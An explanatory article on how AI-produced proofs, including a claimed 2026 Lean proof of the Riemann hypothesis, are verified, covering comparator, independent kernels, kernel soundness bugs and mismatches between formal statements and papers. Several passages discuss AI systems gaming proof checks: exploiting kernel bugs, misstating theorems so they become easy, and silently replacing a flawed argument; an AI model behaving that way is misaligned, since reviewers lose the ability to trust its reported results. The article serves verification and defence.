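1. Someone who wants a proof writes a *challenge* file containing the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The file imports only libraries that this person trusts.
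2. Comparator compiles the challenge and the submitted *solution* in a sandbox, which limits what the code can change on the computer. It then exports both as plain data.
3. It confirms that everything used in the challenge's statement is the same in the solution, including the definitions behind each definition.
4. It confirms that the solution's proof uses only permitted axioms.
5. It runs the exported solution through the kernel.

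The false zeta function would fail at the third step because its definition differs from Mathlib's.

For Alpöge's proof, the community wrote a challenge that imported only Mathlib. On the first evening, a second program, con-leche, used its own version of the comparison to match all five theorems to the challenge. Comparator was still running then, but by the next day it had also confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

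The comparison greatly reduced the amount of code whose meaning people had to trust. Sutherland's exported challenge is 0.35 GB, while the exported proof is 61.6 GB. The theorems' meaning depends only on the challenge, which consists of the five statements and the parts of Mathlib and Lean they rely on. Even if Alpöge's own definitions had misleading names or made no sense to a reader, that would not change what he had proved.

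This protection weakens if the challenge leaves part of the statement for the solver to fill in, though Alpöge's theorems had no such blanks. The documentation gives an example that also uses the Riemann hypothesis. The challenge asks whether the hypothesis is true by leaving a blank and requiring a proof that the hypothesis is equivalent to whatever fills it. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a solver can fill the blank with the hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator would accept this, so somebody has to look at what went into the blank.

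### Whether the proof is valid

Sutherland ran every compiled module through Lean's kernel a second time, using a tool called leanchecker. This catches theorems that code has added without the kernel's approval, but it doesn't protect against every attack. According to Lean's manual, an earlier version of the tool loads compiled files without checking their format, so an attacker could craft a file that misleads it. Compiling is also risky because Lean is a programming language, and a file's author can include code that runs during compilation. That code could delete the user's files or tamper with the programs that will check the proof.

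An exported proof avoids this danger because it is only a list of definitions, statements and terms, which a checker reads without running anything in it. Malicious code could alter the file during export, but this wouldn't help an attacker. The file must still contain a valid proof of the statement in the challenge, and a valid proof is acceptable however it was produced.

The export also allows people to use checkers that have no code in common with Lean's. Kernels sometimes have bugs, and two independently written kernels are unlikely to share one. On the first day, two such kernels accepted the whole export:

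| Kernel | Time | Threads | Time × threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoda | 27 min 42 s | 80 | 37 hours |
| con-leche | 3 min 15 s | 64 | 3.5 hours |

con-leche also comes with a formal proof that, if set theory is consistent, its checking method never accepts a false theorem. Joachim Breitner, its author, recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had only just created it when people needed it for the Riemann hypothesis.

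Some of Sutherland's other runs didn't succeed at first. A third kernel, lean4lean, accepted 175,182 modules but reached its step limit on the other five, then accepted those with a higher limit. The version of con-leche bundled with Lean gave no verdict because it didn't support one of the types in the proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer version. These were failures of completeness, and both programs reported that they couldn't finish, so nobody mistook the outcome for a flaw in the proof.

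By the following day, Lean's official kernel and several other checkers had also accepted the export, and the communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Experience with earlier AI proofs also supported it. Aaronson observed on the day of the announcement that several AI results without a Lean certificate had been retracted, but none with one. Buzzard gives the example of 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, a little under half of them with some Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

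### What the check cost

Finding the proof took far more effort than checking it. Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that Alpöge guided the model for months, and doubts that current AI could have found the proof alone. By contrast, con-leche checked about 1.47 million declarations (definitions, theorems and the like) at more than 7,000 a second.

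The check took little computation, mainly because the proof specified every step and the kernel did not have to search for them. Any failed attempts that came first do not make the accepted proof less reliable, because a sound kernel accepts no wrong proofs, however many it is given.

It also needed very little expert time. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later called this a joke and put the figure at about 60,000. A referee reading ten pages a day would need over 16 years to read 60,000 pages, and could still miss a mistake.

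The computation needs more memory than an ordinary laptop has. Sutherland estimates that con-leche needs about 50 GB of memory for this proof, and that checking the downloaded export with comparator takes roughly 100 GB of memory and 70 GB of disk space. A university or company can easily provide such a machine, and anyone else can rent one.

These figures don't include the years people had spent building Mathlib, writing independent kernels and agreeing on how to state the hypothesis. That work serves every theorem checked in Lean, so little of it should be counted toward this one. For a subject that Mathlib doesn't yet cover, somebody would first have to write and vet the definitions, which could take much longer than running the kernels.

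Alpöge admitted he had made the proof's Lean code long on purpose, because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. A second edition, meant to be more readable, has 300,000 lines.

Rubinstein's team ran the 76,000-line version through comparator, which confirmed that the five statements matched the challenge, and six kernels accepted the proof, so nobody had to compare its reasoning with that of the old proof. The run took five hours, much longer than con-leche took to check the original. Line counts are therefore a poor guide to checking time. The choice of kernel matters a great deal, and Lean's own kernels use only one thread.

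### A proof that people can't yet follow

The kernel checks only whether a theorem is true, but mathematicians also want to know why. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results, all with Lean proofs, by how well people have "digested" them.

The first two concern equations for the flow of fluids, and show that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. People can read the proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, has a broadly clear strategy but still needs work to become a professionally written proof. The Riemann proof comes last because it exists only in Lean. From a very early look, it seemed to Tao to use the full power of modern work in two deep areas of number theory, the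 Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. He expects mathematicians to need some time to understand it, though they can at least ask Alpöge questions.

Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which will probably take years. By then, AI may have produced many more results that mathematicians need to understand in the same way.

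Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a widespread view among mathematicians that proofs have always been a proxy for human understanding. A proof that nobody understands cannot serve as that proxy. Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for explaining where a proof's ideas come from, comparable to the credit people have received for proving open problems.

In September, before the fluid results appeared, Tao (2026) raised a related worry about the Navier–Stokes problem. He argued that solving it would have little direct use, since engineers and forecasters already simulate fluids well. He thought much of the problem's value lay in the advances that work on it might inspire, and that a solution produced mainly by AI could spoil the problem for that purpose.

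Rubinstein has started to explain the proof in a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, that covers only the zeta function. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves from published theorems, and an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces that bound to thirteen further hypotheses, stated in classical terms, but proves none of them outright. Readers can now follow some of the argument, but they still have to rely on the Lean code for the hardest part.

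On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a very different attempt to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alessandro Masullo wrote the 940-page draft without AI, and that Vakil posted it a year earlier than planned. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the proof, found with the help of AI models. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Masullo himself considers the manuscript far from ready.

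Masullo's draft is less than a sixtieth as long as the written version of Alpöge's proof, and people can read it, but they can't quickly establish that it is right. AI readers can speed up the search for mistakes, and an expert can then confirm each one, but the draft could still have been wrong if they had found none. Its ideas may prove useful even if the argument fails, whereas Alpöge's proof is certainly correct but mathematicians have so far learned little from it.

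Any written account of Alpöge's proof will also need careful readers, because the kernels that accepted the Lean code can't check an English description of it. A mistake in a future version of Rubinstein's guide wouldn't invalidate the Lean proof, but somebody would have to find the mistake by reading.

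## Errors in the proof checker itself

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, four months before it accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An outdated copy of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, also accepted the invalid disproof.

Collatz conjectured that repeating a certain procedure from any positive whole number eventually leads to 1. The procedure is to halve the number if it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The problem was still open in July.

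Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, gives the timeline in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published the disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof in Lean, and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour and released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

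A proof of `False` is much worse than a single wrong theorem because it can be used to prove every statement, including both the Collatz conjecture and its negation. According to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026, the bug worked even against comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking untrusted proofs.

### What went wrong

The bug was in how the kernel handled *nested inductive types*, which are types defined partly through containers of themselves. For example, a family tree consists of a person and a list of smaller family trees. Lean's logic requires the kernel to type-check every part of such a definition. In some cases the kernel skipped a part because the programmers had left out the check, so the logic itself was not at fault.

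nanoda did make that check but lacked an unrelated one. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and its fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, so the disproof got past only a copy that nobody had updated. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official one because its code for these types is a translation of the official code.

Kumar believes the two bugs were found so close together by coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who later created con-leche, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become good enough to find such bugs.

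Ordinary Lean code could not have triggered the kernel's bug, because the software that translates source code into terms performs the check that the kernel omitted. To trigger the bug, an author had to bypass this translator, and some people proposed blocking that bypass. De Moura rejected the idea. The translator is deliberately untrusted, and an attacker could avoid it anyway by writing compiled files directly. Fixing the kernel avoided adding a large program to the trusted base, which relying on the translator would have required.

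### The search for more bugs

Lean's kernel had a good record until then. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel than the one in Coq, an older proof assistant, partly because soundness bugs were periodically reported in Coq. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its release history.

Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 describe a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Exploiting it required malicious code running in the same process as Lean's kernel. Such code could already get a bad proof accepted by more direct means. Comparator keeps such code out of the kernel's process, so the bug did not put its users at risk.

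After the Collatz disproof, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI searched the kernel for bugs with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. This led to six fixes. Lean's release notes of 10 August 2026 list three of the faults as soundness bugs, one as a possible soundness bug, and two as neither. Only one of the six affected proofs checked with comparator.

Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more faults, each of which allowed a proof of `False`. According to Lean's release notes of 14 September 2026, two were in the kernel and one was in the *runtime*, the supporting code that manages memory while a Lean program runs. Triggering any of the three required deliberately constructed input.

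The table shows how nanoda did on these faults and the Collatz bug.

| Fault in Lean | Fix released | Did nanoda reject the false proofs? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check behind the Collatz disproof | 28 July | Only if up to date |
| Six mistakes from Selsam's first search | 10 August | Caught all six |
| Comparisons whose result depended on earlier comparisons | 21 August | Yes |
| Misjudging whether a term is a statement or ordinary data | 21 August | No |
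| Overflowing counter that corrupted memory | 21 August | Not affected |

People were looking for these faults, and it is less clear whether an AI system would exploit one without being asked. On the Xena blog, Buzzard describes a sceptic who concludes from the soundness bug and AI models' tendency to cheat that a Lean check doesn't tell us much. Buzzard thinks the truth is more subtle. Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to.

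This is reassuring about current agents, but models have exploited weak tests of program code, and training that rewards accepted proofs could encourage the same behaviour. How often a kernel bug lets a false proof through also depends on the generator. One that makes only accidental errors would almost never trigger the bug, while one that has learned to exploit it could succeed every time.

### Paulson's criticism

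Two days after the Collatz fix, Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, criticised Lean's design. Lean stores complete proofs as terms, which other programs can recheck, whereas Isabelle follows Milner's approach and needs to keep only the theorems. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car everywhere and finding that it doesn't work when the first one breaks down.

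De Moura drew the opposite lesson in his postmortem, published on 1 August. The disproof had needed two distinct bugs in two programs, and nanoda had caught everything in Selsam's first search.

Paulson and de Moura can both be right, because Paulson was asking whether a second checker had ever discovered a bug and de Moura was asking whether one would stop an attack. Selsam's models, not nanoda, discovered the faults, by searching for them, but nanoda would have protected anyone who accepted only proofs that it also passed. The lack of earlier discoveries is weak evidence against independent checkers, since Lean 3's kernel had no reported soundness bugs for them to catch.

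De Moura's perfect record ended when nanoda accepted one of the later false proofs, according to Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026. The developers believe lean4lean did not have this fault, although it had shared the Collatz bug. Running both nanoda and lean4lean would therefore probably have stopped either proof, provided nanoda was up to date.

Stored proofs have another advantage that Paulson's comparison leaves out. An exported proof can be checked without running its author's code. The August release notes list six definite or possible soundness bugs, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug, and four of them did not affect comparator's users. In Milner's design, the programming language has to protect the kernel from other code in the same program. That protection may be enough when colleagues write the code, but it is a lot to rely on when an untrusted AI system does.

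Paulson's other criticism was that Lean puts too much in its kernel. Isabelle starts from a few basic principles and constructs recursive data types and functions from them. This is laborious, but the constructions lie outside the kernel, so a mistake in one cannot make the system inconsistent. Lean builds nested inductive types into the kernel, and the Collatz bug occurred in the code that handles them.

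This criticism has held up better. Breitner thinks the theory behind these types is plausible, but agrees that implementing them involves difficult bookkeeping. In August he released a tool that reconstructs Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that their rules hold, much as Isabelle does. It caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent built using the comparison fault. Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels too.

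Still, a smaller logic wouldn't have prevented the memory fault, which was outside the logic. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, though few. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light or HOL4, two proof assistants with smaller kernels, or Candle, a version of HOL Light that has been proved correct.

### When two checkers fail together

June slides from Lean (2026) give the case for having several kernels, because a disagreement between two of them exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. But comparing two kernels doesn't expose the error if both accept the same false proof.

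If each of two kernels has a 10% chance of containing an exploitable bug at any given time, and these chances are independent, the chance that both contain one is only 1%. Copying code raises that figure, as lean4lean shows. So does sharing a runtime, because a memory fault can then affect both kernels even if they were written separately.

Programmers can also make the same mistake independently. Lean's Kernel Arena runs 36 checkers on a collection of valid and invalid proofs. In late November, six of them accepted the same invalid proof. Their names suggest that the six include two pairs of related programs, which would leave four separate designs, and they are written in five programming languages. Writing a checker in a new language therefore does not guarantee that it will fail on different proofs from the others.

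Even the 1% figure measures only how often both kernels have a bug, not the chance that an attack succeeds. An attacker who knows of a bug in each may be able to exploit both in a single proof, as the Collatz disproof did, and that proof will pass every time. A second kernel protects much better against honest mistakes than against attacks, because a mistake would have to trigger both bugs by chance.

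Publishing a fix can also help attackers find the flaw in copies that people have not updated. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default, and the developers track changes to nanoda daily.

### Kernels with a proof of their own

On 30 July, Breitner asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify every step in a simple system of set theory. Users would not have to trust the modified checker, because each accepted proof would carry its own justification, like the certificates in LEDA. The approach handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, so Breitner abandoned it.

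Breitner's next checker, con-leche, has a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. Lean has included the checker since October.

The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, the collection has a model in set theory. In the model, every type corresponds to a set, and every term of that type to a member of the set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so a proof of `False` would correspond to a member of a set that has no members. Con-leche's algorithm therefore cannot accept one.

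The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checking algorithm, including missing checks like the one behind the Collatz disproof. The proof doesn't slow the program down. On Mathlib, con-leche runs about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

In the arena's November results, con-leche was slightly less complete than the official kernel. It rejected 94 of 97 invalid proofs, accepted 144 of 150 valid ones, and declined to judge the other nine. The official kernel got all 247 right.

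The consistency proof covers con-leche's source code, but a computer runs the machine code that Lean's compiler produces from it. To guard against faults in Lean's compiler and runtime, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into con-ron, a Rust program with a different compiler and runtime. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron follows con-leche's algorithm. A fault in Lean's compiler could make con-leche accept a false proof, but Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have the same fault.

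### Whether the proof is circular

Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof, although the same kernel had recently accepted false proofs. Con-leche's soundness requires the kernel to check only this one proof correctly, so the reasoning is less circular than it may look. The proof could be wrong only if it contained an error that also triggered an unknown bug in the kernel. The three later faults that Selsam found needed deliberately constructed input, so an honest mistake would be unlikely to trigger a similar fault.

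The mistake could also have been deliberate, since an AI model wrote the proof, but an exploit would have to get past other kernels too. The arena uses an export of con-leche as a test, and 27 of the 36 checkers accept it, including nanoda. People can also keep rechecking this one proof as kernels improve, whereas a kernel that serves as a gate has to withstand every new file anyone submits.

A contradiction in Lean's logic would be a more serious problem. In an inconsistent logic, one can prove anything, including that con-leche is sound. Every kernel that correctly followed the rules would accept that proof, so running more kernels would not help. The protection against this predates con-leche. *Lean's Type Theory*, cited in *Lean4Lean*, showed that Lean's logic is consistent if a certain version of set theory is.

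### What people still have to trust

That version of set theory is somewhat stronger than ZFC, the standard axioms, which are enough for most mathematics. Modelling Lean's types also requires *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes translations from ZFC into a type theory like Lean's, and from such a type theory back into ZFC with inaccessible cardinals added. A contradiction in ZFC would also undermine ordinary proofs on paper. One that came only from the inaccessible cardinals would affect much less of mathematics, but con-leche's guarantee would still fail.

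As with any formal proof, someone also has to read the statement of con-leche's consistency. For con-ron, the trusted base includes Aeneas, which has to represent the Rust program correctly in Lean.

Both kernels also depend on ordinary software, which can give wrong answers even when the kernel's own code is right. Lean uses the GMP library for arithmetic on very large whole numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 had bugs that could make Lean accept false results in rare cases, and until August some official Linux releases of Lean used version 6.1.2. Lean now requires GMP 6.3.0 or later. An independent kernel that doesn't use GMP would catch those errors.

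The processor and memory also have to work correctly. con-leche and con-ron have different compilers, but a hardware fault could affect both if they run on the same computer. Running them on different machines reduces this risk.

Lean now has a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel and four others. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption, instead of risking a wrong verdict. In October, de Moura warned that rechecking with external kernels does not scale to the largest projects. One project already had more than 50 million lines, and people were proposing libraries of over a billion. The developers want a more compact export format and kernels that recheck only what has changed.

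## When the formal statement is not the claim in the text

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is 3 or more. On the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version with a mistake in it. With the variables renamed, it looks like this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all", and ℕ means the natural numbers. Lean compiles this statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

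No kernel can catch this mistake, because the statement about numbers from 0 upwards is as well formed as the one about numbers from 1 upwards, and nothing in the file shows which one the author meant. Comparator can't catch it either, because it only compares one Lean statement with another. Someone who knows the theorem has to read the line and add the condition that x and y are greater than 0.

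Buzzard's version does little harm, because it is false and anyone who tried to prove it would get stuck. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are worse. The twin prime conjecture says that for every n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. Suppose somebody formalises it as "for every n there is a p such that, if p is a prime greater than n, then p + 2 is prime". Then p = 0 always works, because 0 is never greater than n and the "if" never applies. Lean would accept a one-line proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calls the result of such an error "a theorem that is true and off target".

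The danger grows when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof. Suppose it attempts 1,000 hard problems, misstates 5% of them in a way that makes them easy, and can prove 10% of the rest. The kernel then accepts proofs of 95 intended theorems and 50 easy ones that nobody asked for. All 145 proofs are valid, but about a third of them prove the wrong statement.

Ordinary mathematical notation makes such mistakes easy. *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) lists six things an integral from a to b could mean in Lean. Two of them differ when b is less than a. For the constant function 1, the integral from 1 to 0 is −1 under the usual convention, but the integral over the set of points from 1 up to 0 is 0, because that set is empty.

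### OpenAI's papers and their Lean code

The mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 show how a reader can mistake one theorem for another even when nobody has made an error. There were 722 papers, often more than one per problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems at 372, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given its model. OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%.

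Buzzard counts theorems instead, and finds 290 that come with Lean code. For around 38 of these, or 13%, the code leaves out the paper's main theorem. In some cases it proves only intermediate results. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open in commutative algebra since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is not the conjecture but the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive in itself. theHigherGeometer (2026), who posts on a social network for mathematicians, believes the same is true of the release's document on the homotopy hypothesis, an idea linking topology and category theory.

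OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company is sharing formalisations of "many of the proofs" and will add more. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard's impression is that the company published the papers while some formalisations were unfinished.

Labels can mislead people who don't open the files. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of part of the release, groups related papers into families and puts a "Lean" badge on each family that has a formalisation. Because its 40 families in theoretical computer science contain 73 papers, a reader can't tell from a badge which paper the code belongs to, let alone which theorem it proves.

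The 13% counts only theorems that are plainly missing, so it is also not an error rate for the release. A statement that looks like the paper's theorem but differs in one condition would take longer to spot. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the papers. Six days later, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that many of the pairs of text and code "diverge in subtle or significant ways". In mid-November, Buzzard noted that people still hadn't tested many of the papers systematically, though he had no reason to expect the tests to fail.

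Some of the statements are easy to review. One of the strongest results is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own zeta function, so Leech and colleagues saw little room for rigging.

### Statements that rest on thousands of lines

Other statements need far more reading, such as the Hodge conjecture, with its 10,000 lines of supporting code, and the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. According to this theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the *sporadic groups*.

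The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification. Buzzard reports that the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Only about 5,600 of those lines affect what the theorem means, because they contain the definitions. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. In his view, by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

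A successful proof is good evidence against mistakes that make a theorem false, but not against mistakes that make it easier to prove. Suppose the library defined one sporadic group wrongly, so that the real group was missing from the list. Then the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false, and a proof would be impossible. But the claim would still be true if a mistake put an extra group on the list, or if the definition of "simple" were too narrow.

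People can catch some of the remaining mistakes by proving known facts about each definition. For example, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so a definition that gives it any other size is wrong. People can also avoid long definitions. The preferred problems for Lean's leaderboard for AI formalisation can be stated mostly with Mathlib's existing definitions, plus a page or so of extra code.

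### The Navier–Stokes paper

A formal statement can match a paper's main theorem even though the written proof has never been checked. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* makes this complaint about OpenAI's most famous result.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a written proof that a smooth fluid flow can break down, and a Lean formalisation that GPT-6 Astra had completed in another 17 hours. The Lean code proves two of the four statements in the official prize problem. One is that, for a fluid filling all of space, some smooth starting flow and smooth external force have no smooth solution that lasts forever with bounded energy. The other is similar but concerns flows that are periodic in space.

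Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the formalisation gives no assurance about the written proof. They separate two tasks that people call *autoformalisation*, the translation of ordinary mathematical prose into a formal language by AI:

- **Proving a fixed statement.** The theorem is already in Lean, and the AI uses the written proof as a guide. It keeps revising its Lean proof until the kernel accepts one.
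- **Translating a whole text.** The AI must turn every definition, statement and argument into Lean without changing its meaning.

A valid formal proof can hide errors in the text it was meant to formalize. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. The theorem was true, but the kernel checked only the corrected proof, so its acceptance was no evidence that the original argument was valid.

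In the Navier–Stokes case, they found two mismatches. One concerns a lemma that bounds the derivatives of one function using those of another. To bound derivatives up to order m, the paper needs m + 4 derivatives of the other function, but the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, a stronger assumption that makes the theorem weaker.

The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper relies on a published theorem, but the Lean proof avoids that theorem and arrives at a different bound. Neither bound clearly implies the other.

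Neither mismatch shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is. In the first case, the stronger bound should hold too. Both versions add up terms over a grid of pairs of whole numbers. At distance r from the centre, the paper's terms shrink like 1/r³ and Lean's like 1/r⁴. The number of grid points at that distance grows in proportion to r, so the paper's total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. So the paper's bound follows if an earlier estimate it uses is right. The extra derivative made the Lean proof less efficient, but the proof still reached the final theorem.

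Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two bounds they suspected, and it described each discrepancy between the text and the code in a little over three minutes. They then had to compare the two by hand, which they call delicate and very time-consuming.

The paper's argument doesn't weaken the main result. The formal theorem holds regardless of the written proof, as Bastounis and colleagues agree. Avigad and colleagues, seven experts in formalisation, also have little doubt that the solution is correct, though they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. OpenAI's description of the code was also narrower than the claim being criticised. On the code's page, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, OpenAI says that the code formalises the "results presented in" the papers, which need not include every step of their proofs. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

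The complaint matters more to mathematicians who want to use the paper. Someone who borrows the lemma with m + 4 derivatives can't cite the Lean code to support it, because the code proves a different lemma. People who want to learn from the argument also need the written version to be right. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes claims that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

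### Why no program can translate everything

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can handle every mathematical text faithfully. In their example, a textbook defines N as the smallest natural number n for which some equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists.

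N is not always defined. If the equation is x + y = n, then x = n and y = 0 is a solution for every n, so there is no N. Lean code can hide this because Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. N then becomes 0, r becomes 1, and Lean accepts the remark even though the textbook's definition gives N no value.

A faithful translator would have to refuse in such cases, and to do that reliably it would have to work out whether N exists. For any computer program, one can write a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. N therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input, and no algorithm can decide that for every program.

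Even a magic device that answered every question of the form "does this program halt on this input?" wouldn't be enough. It could test the inputs one at a time, but if the program halted on all of them, the search would never end. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other way of using it works, and that more elaborate definitions make the problem harder without limit.

The theorem is correct, but it applies to a translator that must always either give a faithful translation or report that none exists. It does not cover a translator that may also answer "I can't tell", or one that requires a proof that N exists before translating the remark. The latter would give up completeness to keep soundness, like a checker that requires a proof that a program halts. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a trustworthy translator will sometimes be unable to tell, and say that they will publish designs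 for one.

A result about all possible texts also doesn't show that a particular statement is impossible to review. A mathematician who knows Lean can find the mistake in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem by reading two lines. The theorem doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches either, since they didn't involve undefined numbers. They arose because the AI system had to produce a proof the kernel would accept but didn't have to follow the paper.

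### How often translations are wrong

Counting how much of a translation compiles is easy, but experts have to read it to find out how much is faithful. The two figures can be far apart, as they were in a project at Meta. In spring 2026, the company said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 45,000 checked declarations in some 500,000 lines.

Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who looked at the results. Meta reported that it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. In a book on algebraic geometry, Meta counted about 60% as proved, but Brian Nugent found that this material seemed to be exactly what Mathlib already contained.

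These comments cover two of the 26 books and come from a discussion that critics chose to quote, so they don't give an error rate for the whole project. But the gap between 56% and 0% is too large for strict marking to explain. Meta had tested the translations for faithfulness, mostly by using other AI models, and those models evidently missed errors that a human expert found in almost every statement he read.

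Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* is a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean. A notice on the site says that Lean's kernel has accepted the code, but that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the papers.

### Company policies written as logic

Businesses face the same difficulty when they want a program to check a chatbot's answers against their rules. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service for this called Automated Reasoning checks. It works in four steps:

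1. The customer uploads a document, such as an airline's rules for changing tickets. The service breaks it into small units and translates these into logical rules about a set of variables.
2. The customer reviews the rules and variables, corrects them and runs tests.
3. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into the same variables.
4. A program checks by logic whether the answer is consistent with the rules.

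In an example from AWS, an airline corrects the spelling of a passenger's name only if the request comes by email within 24 hours of purchase. Suppose a passenger phones three hours after buying a ticket, and the chatbot says the correction is fine. The variables would record that the request did not come by email, that three hours had passed and that the chatbot allowed the change. These values break the rule, so the check fails.

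The last step is as exact as a kernel's check, but both translations can go wrong. The airline's rule could become "a change is allowed only if the request comes by email within 24 hours" or "a change is allowed if the request comes by email within 24 hours". The first version can't be used to confirm that a change is allowed, because there could be further conditions. The second can't be used to rule a change out, so it would not catch the chatbot's mistake about the phone call. The passenger's words can also be unclear, since a ticket bought "yesterday" could have been bought 10 or 40 hours ago.

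The accuracy figures come from AWS itself, and their wording varies. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which is a maximum rather than an average. Read literally, the figure measures completeness, not the false acceptance rate, which matters more to an airline worried about wrong answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* applies the 99% only to "unambiguous translations" into logic, which excludes the cases where translation is most likely to fail.

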